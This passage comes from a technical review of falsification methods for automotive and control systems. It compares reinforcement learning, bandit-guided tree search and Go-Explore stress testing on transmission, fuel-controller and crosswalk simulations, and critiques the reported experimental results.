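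Asynchronous advantage actor-critic, or A3C, explores through a randomised policy. One network, the actor, outputs a bell curve for each pedal, and the learner draws the pedal position from that curve. Another network, the critic, predicts the total reward from the current state. When a drawn position leads to more reward than the critic predicted, the actor makes similar positions more likely. The search explores widely while the curve is wide, but the curve can narrow as certain positions keep leading to high reward, which moves the search towards exploitation without a preset schedule.

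A3C normally runs many simulations in parallel to stabilise its learning, but Yamagata and colleagues ran it as a single process, which they think may have hurt its results. They also gave it a memory of earlier steps, which the Q-learner lacks.

### Nine requirements, 200 episodes per search

Akazaki and colleagues wrote nine requirements for the car, φ1 to φ9, and ran every method 20 times on each, with at most 200 episodes per search. The table gives the falsification rate and the median number of episodes for six of the requirements. A search that found nothing counts as 200 episodes.

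| Requirement | Q-learning | A3C | Simulated annealing | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| φ1: engine speed stays below a limit | 100%, 24.5 | 100%, 16.5 | 65%, 118.5 | 10%, 200 |
| φ3: after a shift from second gear to first, no quick return to second | 5%, 200 | 75%, 44 | 20%, 200 | 85%, 26.5 |
| φ4: after a shift into first gear, the car stays in first for a second | 10%, 200 | 75%, 67.5 | 20%, 200 | 85%, 26.5 |
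| φ7: speed stays below a limit | 100%, 63 | 65%, 125 | 0%, 200 | 0%, 200 |
| φ8: speed never stays within a narrow band for 25 seconds | 95%, 52 | 80%, 72 | 90%, 83 | 75%, 21 |
| φ9: the engine never runs fast for 20 seconds outside fourth gear | 100%, 12 | 95%, 46 | 15%, 200 | 5%, 200 |

The learners needed significantly fewer episodes than the baselines on five of the nine requirements, and significantly more on one, φ4. The difference was largest on φ7, where Q-learning succeeded in all 20 searches and both baselines failed in all 20.

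Yamagata and colleagues found that holding the throttle and the brake fully down together is enough to violate φ9. A tester who tried the four combinations of fully pressed and fully released pedals, each held for a whole run, would find this in at most four runs. Full throttle without braking is the obvious candidate for φ7, and in the earlier robustness example it broke a speed limit of 120 within 20 seconds. So the learners' most impressive results may show mainly that they reach extreme, sustained inputs quickly, while the baselines have to push dozens of separate numbers to their limits. Those four runs, written by hand, would have been a useful extra baseline.

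The same tendency explains the failures on φ3 and φ4. Akazaki and colleagues report that Q-learning tended to choose extreme pedal positions, which do not produce the rapid gear changes that violate both requirements. A3C, with its random draws, did much better. As with the earlier gear requirements, the robustness also gives neither learner a gradual signal to follow.

This first study has several limitations. Akazaki and colleagues tried up to three step lengths for each method and reported only the best one. A tester with a new system wouldn't know the best step length and would have to run several searches to find it. They also devised φ7, φ8 and φ9 themselves, and two of these produced the widest gaps. The nine requirements probably amount to fewer than nine independent tests, because each baseline has identical results on φ1 and φ2, and again on φ3 and φ4. Using library defaults is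 a fair way to show that a method works without tuning, but those defaults may suit much longer training than 200 episodes, so the learners could be better than they look here. The study also covers only one model and doesn't include random sampling as a baseline.

### Random sampling joins the comparison

Yamagata and colleagues addressed most of these points. They ran 100 searches per requirement on the transmission, reported every step length, added uniform random sampling and tested two more models. The table shows the percentage of searches that found a violation with steps of 1, 5 and 10 seconds.

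| Requirement | Q-learning (1 / 5 / 10 s) | Random sampling (1 / 5 / 10 s) |
|---|---|---|
| φ1 | 100 / 56 / 4 | 0 / 5 / 26 |
| φ3 | 47 / 0 / 0 | 100 / 0 / 0 |
| φ6: if the engine stays slow for 10 seconds, so does the car for the next 10 | 100 / 100 / 100 | 0 / 39 / 100 |
| φ7 | 41 / 96 / 100 | 0 / 0 / 0 |
| φ8 | 94 / 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 / 100 |
| φ9 | 72 / 100 / 92 | 0 / 2 / 23 |

The step length matters about as much as the choice of algorithm. On φ1, Q-learning drops from 100% to 4% when the step grows from one second to ten, while random sampling improves from 0% to 26%. Longer steps help random sampling because they make sustained inputs more likely. Suppose a violation needs more than 90% throttle for ten seconds. A sampler that draws a new position every second has a one in ten billion chance (0.1¹⁰) of producing that input, compared with one in ten if it draws once for the whole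 ten seconds. Violating the gear requirements takes fast input changes instead, and no method violated φ3 or φ4 with steps longer than one second.

φ7 remains a clear win for learning. Random sampling ran 20,000 episodes at each step length without a single violation. With 95% confidence, its median wait at any one step length is therefore at least about 4,600 episodes, while Q-learning with ten-second steps succeeded every time, with a median of 82.

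Random sampling did better than every other method on φ3, φ4, φ5 and φ8. The cross-entropy method's win on the two gear requirements in 2018 is weak evidence for cross-entropy, because random sampling with one-second steps broke both in 100% of searches, while cross-entropy broke them in 75% and 86%. Running a few dozen random episodes before any learning would take little simulator time. Based on the median number of episodes that Yamagata and colleagues report, 50 random episodes would break each of these four requirements at least three times out of four. Yamagata and colleagues also suggest combining reinforcement learning with random sampling.

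A3C did worse than in 2018. On φ1 it succeeded in 55% to 73% of searches, depending on the step length, whereas in 2018 it had succeeded in all 20. Yamagata and colleagues had changed some of its settings, and perhaps the limits in the requirements, so the cause of the drop is unclear.

The second model has five cars in a row. The adversary drives the first, and the others follow automatically, speeding up or braking according to the gap ahead. One requirement is that the gap between the last two cars never exceeds 40. Both learners broke this requirement in all 100 searches, with a median of 3 episodes. Cross-entropy also always succeeded but took 29, and random sampling never succeeded. When Yamagata and colleagues hid the cars' positions, so that the learners received only the reward, the learners' success rate on this requirement fell from 100% to 0%. This is the best evidence in either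 study that reacting to the system's state saves runs.

The exact shape of the reward seems to matter much less. On the same model, Yamagata and colleagues multiplied the robustness in the exponent by factors from 0.125 to 4 and found no significant difference. A factor of 1 should reproduce the main experiment's results, but with it A3C broke the gap requirement in only 66% of searches instead of 100%. That difference is too large to be due to chance, so some other setting must have differed.

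The third model is a fuel controller from Toyota, which keeps the ratio of air to fuel in an engine close to a target. The learners did not significantly outperform random sampling on any of its seven requirements. On three of them, random sampling succeeded in 75% to 100% of searches, while Q-learning succeeded in none. The learner observes only the controller's error and operating mode, and the error usually disappears well within the five-second step, so the learner gets little information about how its inputs affected the controller.

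Hidden state was also a problem with ACAS X. *Enhanced Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robustness Falsification of Partially Observable Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) addresses it on the same three models. A network predicts the next few outputs, and the learner uses these predictions together with the history of past outputs. It receives rewards for single steps, for phases of the run and for the final result. The average success rate rose by 39.6% over the baselines, and the number of simulations fell by more than half. However, the prediction network must be trained beforehand, which may require more simulator runs.

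Learning added little computation. Yamagata and colleagues found no significant difference in time per run between the learners and random sampling, so on these models, using fewer runs also saves time.

### A reward based on causes

The reward used by Akazaki and colleagues can stop reflecting what the car does when a requirement contains a time window. In φ6, once the engine has stayed slow for ten seconds, the robustness depends on the smallest speed margin in the next ten seconds. Suppose the limit is 160 and the car reaches 155 before slowing down. The smallest margin stays at 5 until that moment leaves the window, so the learner gets the same reward whether the car drives at 60 or accelerates back to 150.

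Causation monitoring can avoid this problem. It measures how far the present moment is from being a cause of a violation, and *Online Causation Monitoring of Signal Temporal Logic* (2023) shows that this gives more information than monitoring robustness. In the example, the distance would fall from 100 at a speed of 60 to 10 at a speed of 150, so the learner would get credit as soon as it accelerated. For a plain speed limit such as φ7, the reward of Akazaki and colleagues already uses the current margin, so causation monitoring should add nothing. Causation monitoring also can't turn a gear number into a gradual signal.

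Gon, Kundu and Ray built a falsification tool, CRLFal, around this reward and published it in *Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems Using Causation-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (HSCC/ICCPS 2026). CRLFal applies an input, computes the causation measure on the run so far and uses it as the reward for that step, according to *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026). In *Control Synthesis of Cyber-Physical Systems for Real-Time Specifications through Causation-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) use a similar reward for the opposite purpose, to train controllers that meet their requirements. They smooth the reward first because causation values can jump abruptly.

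CRLFal learns with deep deterministic policy gradient, another actor-critic method. Its critic estimates the return of each input in each state, and training moves the actor towards inputs with higher estimated returns. CRLFal stores up to 10,000 past steps and learns from random batches of 64, so each simulated step can contribute to many updates. In the competition that Khandait and colleagues report, CRLFal had a budget of 100 runs per attempt and broke every transmission requirement in all ten attempts. The pedals could change only every five seconds in runs of 33 seconds, which allows about 700 decisions per search. The store therefore never fills, and the learner can reuse everything it has tried. Even so, 700 steps is very little data for an actor network with more than 40,000 weights.

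This actor outputs a single throttle and brake position for each state, whereas A3C's actor outputs a bell curve to draw from. Methods of this kind usually explore by adding random noise to the actor's output. With too little noise, the search uses up its simulator runs on small variations of one drive, and with too much, it approaches random sampling. Khandait and colleagues give the layer sizes, the learning rate and the discount factor of 0.99, but not the amount of noise.

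## Engine and gearbox models: dividing the budget with bandit rules

In a deep learner such as CRLFal, exploration comes from noise, and it is hard to tell afterwards how the learner divided its runs. Zhenya Zhang, Paolo Arcaini, Ichiro Hasuo and their colleagues make the division explicit by treating it as a multi-armed bandit problem. In this problem, a gambler must divide a fixed number of plays among slot machines, called arms, whose average payouts are unknown. In falsification, each arm is a different place to look for a failure, and a play is a batch of simulator runs.

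### Tree search over regions, hill climbing inside them

Zhang, Ernst and colleagues (2018), in *Two-Layered Falsification of Hybrid Systems Guided by Monte Carlo Tree Search*, first applied this idea to the pedal signals of the automatic transmission. They split each 30-second run into five segments with constant pedal positions, and divided the throttle range into three parts and the brake range into five, which gives 15 regions per segment. The upper layer of their method, a tree search, explores by choosing a region for each segment. The lower layer, a hill climber, exploits by looking for the best exact pedal positions inside those regions.

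One iteration works as follows:

1. The tree search follows regions it has already tried, segment by segment, until it reaches a segment with untried regions. It picks one of those at random.
2. The hill climber runs for 5 to 15 seconds of computing time. It has to stay inside the chosen regions, but can set the later segments freely.
3. The lowest robustness it finds becomes the value of the new region. Every earlier choice on the path takes the lowest value found beneath it.

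After 20 to 40 iterations of the tree phase, the hill climber runs for a final 300 seconds in the most promising sequence of regions. The tree phase can use up to 600 of the 900 seconds with 40 iterations of 15 seconds each, or 100 of 400 seconds with 20 iterations of 5 seconds each.

The tree has 813,616 possible nodes, so 40 iterations cover very little of it. In the basic version, the search has to try all 15 regions for the first segment before it can go deeper, which leaves at most 25 iterations for later segments. The tree search therefore mostly determines the first 6 to 12 seconds, and the hill climber determines the rest. A second version uses progressive widening, as in the aircraft study, which lets it go deeper sooner.

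To choose among regions it has tried, the tree search uses an upper-confidence score like the one in the aircraft study:

1 − R / R_max + c·√(2 ln N / n)

R is the lowest robustness found in the region, R_max is the largest value of R in the tree, and n and N are the numbers of visits to the region and to its parent. Suppose R_max is 50 and N is 30. The lowest robustness found is 10 in region A after five visits, and 20 in region B after one. With c = 0.2, B scores 1.12 and A scores 1.03, so the search goes to B. With c = 0.02, A scores 0.82 and B scores 0.65, so the search goes to A.

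Using a minimum avoids the weakness of the averages in the aircraft study, because one good run gives a region a good value for the rest of the search. But it is biased toward regions the search has visited more often, because a minimum can fall but never rise as the number of tries grows.

### What the extra exploration achieved

Zhang and colleagues compared their method with uniform random sampling and with Breach, a falsification tool that runs a hill climber on the whole input signal. They tested eight requirements on three models: the transmission, the Toyota fuel controller and a free-floating robot. The table shows the number of successes in ten searches for five of the requirements. In these experiments, Breach and the basic two-layered method both use CMA-ES, a hill climber that keeps a population of inputs and narrows the distribution it draws new ones from.

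| Requirement | Random | Breach | Two-layered |
|---|---|---|---|
| In third gear, speed stays at 20 or more | 10 | 6 | 10 |
| Speed does not stay between 53 and 57 from second 10 to 30 | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| The car does not reach 100 and then slow to 65 by the last second | 0 | 4 | 7 |
| The engine does not drop from above 4,770 to below 600 revolutions within a second | 0 | 3 | 9 |
| The fuel mixture is never more than 1% off target for four seconds | 10 | 3 | 7 |

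With ten searches each, the difference between 4 and 7 could easily be chance, but the pattern is clear over all eight requirements, or 80 searches. Breach succeeded 56 times with CMA-ES, 30 times with a Nelder–Mead method that explores very little, and 25 times with simulated annealing. The basic two-layered method raised these totals to 73, 66 and 65. Random sampling succeeded 41 times, so two of the three hill climbers did worse than random sampling until the tree search chose where they searched.

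The exploration takes extra time on problems that don't need it. For the requirement about speeds between 53 and 57, Breach took 194 seconds on average and the two-layered method took 697, and both always succeeded. Zhang and colleagues also chose settings for each hill climber that worked well across these same requirements, and a tester with a new system would have to do similar tuning. They report running time in seconds rather than the number of simulator runs, as do the two later studies from this group.

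They tested the exploration constant on the requirement about reaching 100 and then slowing down, with a coarser grid of four regions and up to 60 iterations:

| c | CMA-ES | Nelder–Mead | Simulated annealing | Total out of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 6 | 0 | 1 | 7 |
| 0.2 | 7 | 4 | 8 | 19 |
| 0.5 | 8 | 3 | 9 | 20 |
| 1.0 | 9 | 3 | 8 | 20 |

Too low an exploration constant was harmful, but anything from 0.2 upwards worked about equally well. This result comes from one difficult requirement, and on an easy one a high constant would probably waste time. Raising the time per hill climb from 5 to 20 seconds didn't help either. Successful searches became roughly three times as long, and the number of successes went from 18 to 17 out of 30.

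### The scale problem

The tree search chooses where in the input space to look, but the hill climber still follows the robustness score, which can point it at the wrong signal. For an "or", robustness is the largest margin rather than the smallest, because both parts have to fail before the requirement does:

ρ(φ or ψ) = max(ρ(φ), ρ(ψ))

*Multi-Armed Bandits for Boolean Connectives in Hybrid System Falsification* (Zhang, Hasuo and Arcaini, 2019) uses the example that a car's speed must be above 20 whenever its engine runs above 4,000 revolutions per minute. Equivalently, the engine must be at or below 4,000 or the speed must be above 20. At 3,000 revolutions and a speed of 40, the margins are 1,000 and 20, so the robustness is 1,000, the larger of the two. If the car slows to 21, the speed condition is close to failing, but the robustness is still 1,000, so the hill climber cannot detect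 the progress. Car speed starts to affect the score only once the engine is within about 20 revolutions of its limit. Measuring the engine in revolutions per hour raises the first margin to 60,000 and makes the problem worse, although the car behaves the same.

This is the scale problem. It matters in practice because many industrial requirements have the form "if this happens, that must follow", which is logically equivalent to the "or" statement "either this does not happen, or that follows".

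### One arm for each part of the requirement

Zhang, Hasuo and Arcaini keep the margins of the two parts separate. They treat each part as an arm, and playing an arm means taking one hill-climbing step on that part alone. With their CMA-ES settings, a step moves about ten inputs three times each, so it probably takes around 30 simulator runs.

The reward for an arm is its hill-climbing gain:

(largest robustness so far − latest robustness) / largest robustness so far

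The gain is the share of the original margin that the hill climber has removed. It has no units, so measuring in revolutions per minute or per hour gives the same gain. In round k, the search then plays the arm with the highest sum of gain and exploration bonus. The bonus is c·√(2 ln(k − 1) / n), where n is the number of times the search has played that arm.

Suppose a requirement keeps speed below 135 and the engine below 4,780 rpm, with speed recorded in tenths so that the two signals have similar sizes. The engine limit can't be broken in this model, but the adversary isn't given this information. In a hypothetical search with c = 0.2, the first two rounds play each arm once, and the resulting margins are 500 for the engine and 600 for speed.

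| Round | Engine score | Speed score | Arm played | New margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.24 | 0.24 | engine (tie) | 450 |
| 4 | 0.31 | 0.30 | engine | 440 |
| 5 | 0.31 | 0.33 | speed | 420 |
| 6 | 0.33 | 0.55 | speed | … |

By round 5, the engine arm has removed only 12% of its margin in two further steps, and the bonus for the neglected speed arm has grown enough for that arm to overtake the engine arm. The first step on speed removes 30%, and the search stays with speed. A hill climber that follows the ordinary "and" rule would start with the engine, which has the smaller margin, and could remain stuck on a limit it can never break.

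This happened to Breach in experiments by Zhang, Hasuo and Arcaini. They took five versions of this requirement, each with a different speed limit, and multiplied the speed signal and its limit by various factors. The table shows the average number of successes in 30 searches.

| Speed multiplied by | Breach | Bandit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 29.6 | 29.4 |
| 1 | 11.2 | 28.0 |
| 10 | 0.4 | 27.6 |
| 1,000 | 0.2 | 28.0 |

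Putting both signals on the same scale, here by multiplying speed by ten, nearly eliminates Breach's successes. Breach does best when speed is a hundred times too small, because the speed margin is then always the smallest and the hill climber works on the part that can fail. So even a tester who knows the range of every signal can't choose the right scale without knowing which part will fail.

An "or" needs an extra step because it fails only when both parts are false at the same moment. When the hill climber works on one part, the method measures that part's margin only at moments when the other part is already false. If the margin becomes negative, the search has found a failure. This works only if each part is fairly easy to break by itself. Otherwise there are usually no such moments, and the hill climber has no margin to reduce.

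The bandit method succeeded significantly more often than Breach, and took less time, on 60 requirements without artificial scaling. These covered the transmission, the fuel controller and a neural network that positions a magnet. The gains were large on the transmission but small elsewhere. For one family of fuel requirements, the average number of successes rose only from 14.4 to 16.4 out of 30. The upper-confidence rule also did slightly better than a simpler rule that plays the leading arm most of the time and a random one otherwise. Random sampling was not among the baselines, although it had done well on several requirements in the earlier studies.

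### ForeSee: searching the structure of the formula

The 2019 method handles a single "and" or "or" with two parts, but real requirements often nest several of these operators. ForeSee, which Zhang, Arcaini, Hasuo and others released in 2021, handles nested requirements with a tree search over the formula. The root is the whole requirement, each branch leads to one of its parts, and each leaf is a single condition such as a speed limit. A path through the tree selects one condition to measure numerically. ForeSee checks only whether the other conditions are true or false, so it never compares margins from different signals.

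When the search reaches a leaf, the hill climber runs on that condition for a fixed number of generations, and the reward is the share of the margin it has removed. On the next visit to that leaf, the hill climber continues from where it stopped.

ForeSee's developers tested it on 30 requirements, with 30 searches each and a limit of 900 seconds. It succeeded more often than Breach on 25 of them, and by a wide margin on 15. It did clearly worse on one, where every part has to fail at once and all are hard to break. Choosing between parts doesn't help there, so the time spent comparing them is wasted. The developers left out run counts because they were consistent with the running times.

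For the 2026 competition, Khandait and colleagues report an exploration constant of 0.2 and ten generations of CMA-ES per playout. Suppose one condition has a gain of 0.9 after its first playout, another has 0.5, and both stay at those values. With c = 0.2, the leading condition gets 24 playouts before the other gets its second. With c = 1, the leading condition gets only two before then, and with c = 0, the other condition never gets a second playout.

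If a generation consists of about ten inputs, a playout takes around 100 simulator runs, and the competition's limit of 1,500 runs allows about 15 playouts. At 0.2, ForeSee would then never return to the second condition, which is risky if search on the first condition makes quick early progress and then gets stuck just short of failure.

In the developers' tests, the best constant depended on the requirement. The success rate was worst with c = 0 on a requirement with a severe scale problem, and with c = 1 on one that Breach falsified in a third of its searches. Fewer generations per playout would use fewer runs on each choice, so ForeSee could switch between conditions more often but would have less evidence about each. In the tests, settings from 5 to 20 generations worked about equally well, and two generations did slightly worse on one of three requirements.

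### Average reward or a single best draw

The upper-confidence rule is designed to limit cumulative regret, which is the total reward lost over all plays by not always choosing the arm with the best average. Bubeck, Munos and Stoltz (2008), in *Pure Exploration in Finitely–Armed and Continuous–Armed Bandits*, contrast a trial of treatments for a severe disease with a test of face creams. Every patient given the worse treatment is a real loss, whereas in the cosmetics test only the product that finally goes on sale matters. Falsification resembles the cosmetics test, since a harmless simulated drive uses only one simulator run, as a near miss does.

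For such cases, Bubeck and colleagues use simple regret, the gap between the best arm's average and that of the arm recommended at the end. They prove that keeping cumulative regret low forces simple regret to stay higher. With an upper-confidence rule, simple regret falls at best as a power of the number of plays, whereas dividing the plays equally among the arms makes it fall exponentially. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012) therefore recommends different algorithms for reducing simple regret, such as Successive Rejects, which drops the worst arm after each of several phases.

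These results apply when n is large. Bubeck and colleagues also show that rules designed for cumulative regret can do better with small or moderate budgets. The two-layered method has 20 to 40 iterations for 15 regions, so the theorem is weak evidence against using an upper-confidence rule there.

A more serious objection is that simple regret is still based on averages. In the pedestrian example at the start, turning back halfway had the worse average but was the only behaviour that caused failures, and the adversary needed to try it about 60 times to be fairly sure of finding one. Suppose an upper-confidence rule scores the two behaviours by their averages, with c = 0.2 and a gap of 0.4 between the averages. After 1,000 episodes, it would have tried turning back only three or four times, and it would need more than 10⁵⁰ episodes to reach 60 tries.

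The literature on extreme bandits addresses this directly. *Extreme Bandits using Robust Statistics* (2021) replaces the sum of rewards in the classical problem with the largest single reward. The corresponding measure of loss, which Carpentier and Valko defined in 2014 and *Extreme bandits* (2026) sets out, is

extreme regret = max over arms k of E[max of n draws from k] − E[max of the n draws actually made]

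The best arm is then the one with the heaviest tail, even if its average is poor, as *Efficient Algorithms for Extreme Bandits* (2022) explains. *Max K-armed bandit* (2017) shows that an ordinary bandit rule can also find this arm if it counts only rewards above a high threshold, at least for a class of heavy-tailed distributions. The exponential reward in the transmission study by Akazaki and colleagues works a little like such a threshold, since it is almost flat until the car gets close to the limit.

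The strictest threshold would be failure itself, with a reward of 1 for a failure and 0 for anything else. The arm with the best average reward would then be the arm most likely to produce a failure. But every reward would be 0 until the first failure, which ends the search, so the adversary still needs a graded score, and that score may rank the wrong arm highest.

*Fast Falsification of Hybrid Systems using Probabilistically Adaptive Input* (2018), by four of the five researchers behind the two-layered method, calls putting the lowest robustness into the upper-confidence formula "plausible, but nevertheless questionable". It also argues that the formula's fixed way of balancing exploration and exploitation is often not optimal for falsification. Its alternative is based on the observation that simple, coarse inputs often break a requirement immediately or after small changes. This fits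 the transmission model, where full throttle without braking for the whole run is enough to break a speed limit of 120.

The extreme-bandit algorithms don't fit these methods perfectly either, because they assume that each arm's distribution stays the same, whereas a hill climber improves as it gets more runs. An arm that looks poor after one step may need ten more. The minimum in the two-layered method and the gain in the other two are attempts to deal with this, but the guarantees for the upper-confidence rule don't carry over to them.

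A comparison of the 2019 method with plain alternation between the two arms would have been useful. For an "and" requirement, alternation takes at most about twice as many steps as always working on the right part, because the two hill climbs are independent. The bandit rule can therefore save at most about half of the runs that alternation needs, and much of the improvement over Breach may come from separating the two margins.

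## A pedestrian at a crosswalk: searching when only failure is rewarded

The bandit rules in the last section compare places to search by how far each has lowered robustness, so they work only with a score that changes before the first failure. Mark Koren, Mykel Kochenderfer and their colleagues at Stanford studied searching without such a score. In their test case, a simulated car approaches a crosswalk on an otherwise empty two-lane road while a pedestrian crosses.

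The car travels at 25 miles per hour and follows a standard rule for keeping a safe distance from the vehicle ahead. It treats the nearest pedestrian in the road as the vehicle ahead and brakes. It ignores anyone who has not yet stepped off the kerb, a known weakness that the researchers left in. The adversary searches for collisions, which count as failures, by setting six numbers at each time step: the pedestrian's acceleration in two directions, and the errors in the car's measurements of the pedestrian's position and velocity.

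According to Koren's thesis, *Approximate methods for validating autonomous systems in simulation* (2021), a tester can almost always force some failure in a large, continuous search space. The crosswalk studies therefore use adaptive stress testing, as in the aircraft case, with a reward that favours likely disturbances.

### Deep reinforcement learning against tree search

Koren, Alsaif and colleagues (2019) compared two adversaries in *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles*. One is the seed-based tree search from the aircraft study. The other is a neural network that receives the pedestrian's position and velocity relative to the car and outputs a normal distribution from which the disturbances are drawn. A distance term in the reward guided both adversaries. They lost 10,000 points if an episode ended without a collision, plus 1,000 for each metre between the car and the pedestrian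 at the end.

The table gives simulation steps rather than iterations because the two programs define an iteration differently. An episode has up to 100 steps. A reward closer to zero means the disturbances were more ordinary.

| Scenario | Tree search: steps, reward | Deep learner: steps, reward |
|---|---|---|
| One pedestrian, 2 m from the lane's centre | 4.9 million, −131 | 0.8 million, −62 |
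| One pedestrian, 4 m away | 18,500, −38 | 0.8 million, −1.7 |
| Two pedestrians | 16.1 million, −161 | 1 million, −52 |

The step counts for tree search are averages for a single search. Koren and colleagues report them multiplied by 100 to represent the calls needed for confidence in the result, and conclude that the deep learner needs less than 1% as many steps in every scenario. That is wrong for the second scenario, where the learner needs 43% as many even with the multiplication. Without it, the learner needed 16% and 6% as many steps as tree search in the first and third scenarios, and 43 times as many in the second. In the second scenario, a pedestrian who keeps walking gets hit, so almost any search finds a collision quickly.

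The two counts also measure different things. Tree search's count stops at the first collision, while the learner's, a round 200 or 250 batches of 4,000 steps, appears to cover a whole training run. The learner may well have found its first collision much earlier. It also had the positions and velocities, which tree search did not, so some of its advantage could come from better information.

Tree search finds less likely paths than the learner because every seed draws all six disturbances at random. It can't set the sensor noise to zero, so small errors add up over the episode. Removing the noise from its paths afterwards raises the first scenario's reward from −131 to −71, close to the learner's −62. With two pedestrians, one seed also determines how both of them move, so tree search can't improve one pedestrian's path while keeping the other's.

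"Likelihood" only loosely describes what either adversary maximised. The penalty for a step is log(1 + M), where M is the Mahalanobis distance, which for a single number is how many standard deviations it lies from the average. Suppose one pedestrian deviates by one standard deviation in each of ten steps, and another by ten standard deviations in a single step. The total penalties are 6.9 and 2.4, so the single large deviation earns the higher reward, even though it is more than 10¹⁹ times less likely under the bell curve assumed to describe pedestrians. The later study, below, improves on this by using M itself as the penalty, which makes the two totals equal but still doesn't match the likelihood.

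### Taking away the distance

For a car and one pedestrian, distance is an obvious guide. For many systems, nobody knows what a near-failure looks like, so Koren and Kochenderfer removed the distance term from the reward in *Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore* (2020). An episode without a collision is then penalized 100,000 points however it ends, plus M for every step. A reward that carries no useful information until the goal is reached is called sparse.

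Three invented episodes show the effect. The distance term here is 10,000 points per metre.

| Episode | Final distance | Sum of M | Reward with distance | Reward without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian walks on steadily | 12 m | 0 | −220,000 | −100,000 |
| Pedestrian hurries towards the car's path | 2 m | 60 | −120,060 | −100,060 |
| Collision | 0 m | 90 | −90 | −90 |

Hurrying scores almost 100,000 points more than steady walking when the reward includes the distance term, but 60 points less when it doesn't. A collision would still score far higher than either, but the learner has no data showing this until a collision occurs.

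A difference of 60 points out of 100,000 still affects training, because the learner updates its network by comparing each return with the return it predicted. Every episode's return includes the 100,000 points, so they cancel and leave only the difference in M. The learner then makes average accelerations more likely and unusual ones rarer, so its next batch contains even fewer pedestrians who hurry.

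The learner is exploiting the wrong thing. It has correctly found what raises its reward, but if ordinary walking doesn't cause a collision, each update takes it further from one. Learning better can therefore make it less likely to find a collision, whereas random sampling doesn't drift this way. Something similar happens in the Atari game Pitfall, where many actions carry small penalties and rewards are rare. Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2019) report in *Go-Explore* that ordinary learning algorithms end up standing still or moving back and forth near the start.

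An obvious fix would be to penalize unlikely disturbances only after the learner finds its first collision. Until then, every episode would score the same, and the learner would behave roughly like random sampling. Koren and Kochenderfer don't test this, although it would have been an easy baseline to add.

The distance term isn't a perfect guide either, because it uses the distance at the end of the episode rather than at the closest approach. In the example settings from the *Tutorial* for AST Toolbox, the group's released software, the car starts 35 metres from the crosswalk and an episode lasts five seconds. A car that never brakes passes the crosswalk after 3.1 seconds and ends about 21 metres beyond it. If it missed the pedestrian by ten centimetres, the episode scores worse than one in which the car stopped safely three metres short.

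### Go-Explore: return first, then explore

Ecoffet and colleagues, then at Uber AI Labs, developed Go-Explore for the Atari games Pitfall and Montezuma's Revenge. In Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to climb down ladders and a rope and jump over a skull before reaching the first key. Random play earns a reward about once in half a million steps.

They blame two problems for the poor results of earlier methods. In detachment, a learner finds a promising area, moves on to another, and can no longer get back to the first. In derailment, random actions throughout an episode often keep the learner from returning to a promising position. If that position is 30 steps in and 10% of actions are random, the learner repeats the path exactly only about 4% of the time (0.9³⁰).

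Go-Explore stores an archive of places it has been, which it calls cells, with a list of actions that leads to each. As Koren and Kochenderfer adapted it to the crosswalk, it repeats four steps:

1. Draw a cell from the archive at random, with better odds for cells that have a higher weight.
2. Return to it by repeating the stored disturbances exactly, with no exploration on the way.
3. From there, draw disturbances uniformly at random until the episode ends.
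4. Add every new cell to the archive. If a cell is already there, keep whichever history scores better or is shorter.

Tree search chooses again at every step down from the root, and its branches in the aircraft study averaged only three or four steps. Go-Explore can skip those choices and start directly from step 40.

A cell's weight is a value estimate multiplied by an exploration bonus. The bonus is

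1 + 0.1/√(times chosen + 0.001) + 0.3/√(times seen + 0.001),

leaving out terms too small to matter. A cell that the search has seen once and never started from scores 4.5. After one start, which also counts as a second sighting, it scores 1.3, and with further visits it approaches 1. So the bonus gives each new cell a good chance of one try and then nearly disappears.

Koren and Kochenderfer set a cell's value to an estimate of the return from that cell onwards. The estimate is negative here, so their printed formula would favour the worst cells. The released code, AST Toolbox's *Source code for ast_toolbox.algos.go_explore*, instead divides 1 by the estimate's absolute value, which favours the best. The preference for ordinary walking therefore still influences which cells the search returns to, but not what it tries from there, because it draws those disturbances uniformly at random.

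### Ten guesses in a row

A toy problem shows how much simulation a search can avoid by returning to the furthest point it has reached. Suppose a failure needs ten correct disturbances in a row, and a random guess is correct with probability 0.1 each time. A random episode succeeds with probability 0.1¹⁰, so the first success takes 10 billion episodes on average. A search that returns to its furthest point needs about ten attempts for each step, or 100 in all. If it can restore that point directly, each attempt simulates only one step. If it has to replay the earlier steps each time, it simulates about 550 steps instead of 100, which is still far fewer than random search needs.

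The saving depends on two assumptions, and the first is that the search can recognise progress. It has to know that its third guess was correct before it makes the fourth. If it can tell only after every second step, it must guess two at a time, and the cost rises quickly as the gaps get longer:

| Progress is visible after | Average attempts |
|---|---|
| every step | 100 |
| every second step | 500 |
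| every fifth step | 200,000 |
| the tenth step only | 10 billion |

Choosing the wrong place to return to slows the search much less. If the search picks uniformly among the points it has reached, instead of always returning to the furthest, it needs 550 attempts rather than 100.

The second assumption is that the search can return to a state it has already reached. This requires a simulator that can save and restore its state, or one that always responds to the same disturbances in the same way. If random effects spoil each replayed step with probability 10%, the search needs about 170 attempts instead of 100, which is tolerable. At 50% it needs about 10,000, and the number of attempts grows exponentially with the length of the episode.

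In the Atari games, Ecoffet and colleagues found that restoring a saved state instead of replaying the actions that led to it cut the number of simulated steps at least tenfold. If a simulator only accepts a complete list of disturbances and runs it from the beginning, each attempt still requires simulating a full episode.

If neither restoring nor replaying works, the search can train a policy to return to a chosen cell. Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2020) did this successfully on both games in *First return, then explore*, though returning then uses simulator steps as well. Sometimes no policy can help. In poker, the 2019 paper's example, no sequence of actions reliably gets a player two aces.

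### Working backwards from a known failure

Go-Explore's random continuations are good at reaching a collision but bad at making it plausible. To make the collision more plausible, Koren and Kochenderfer added a second phase, which uses the backward algorithm from *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration* (Salimans and Chen, 2018). The algorithm needs one successful example, here a known collision, so it can't find the first failure by itself.

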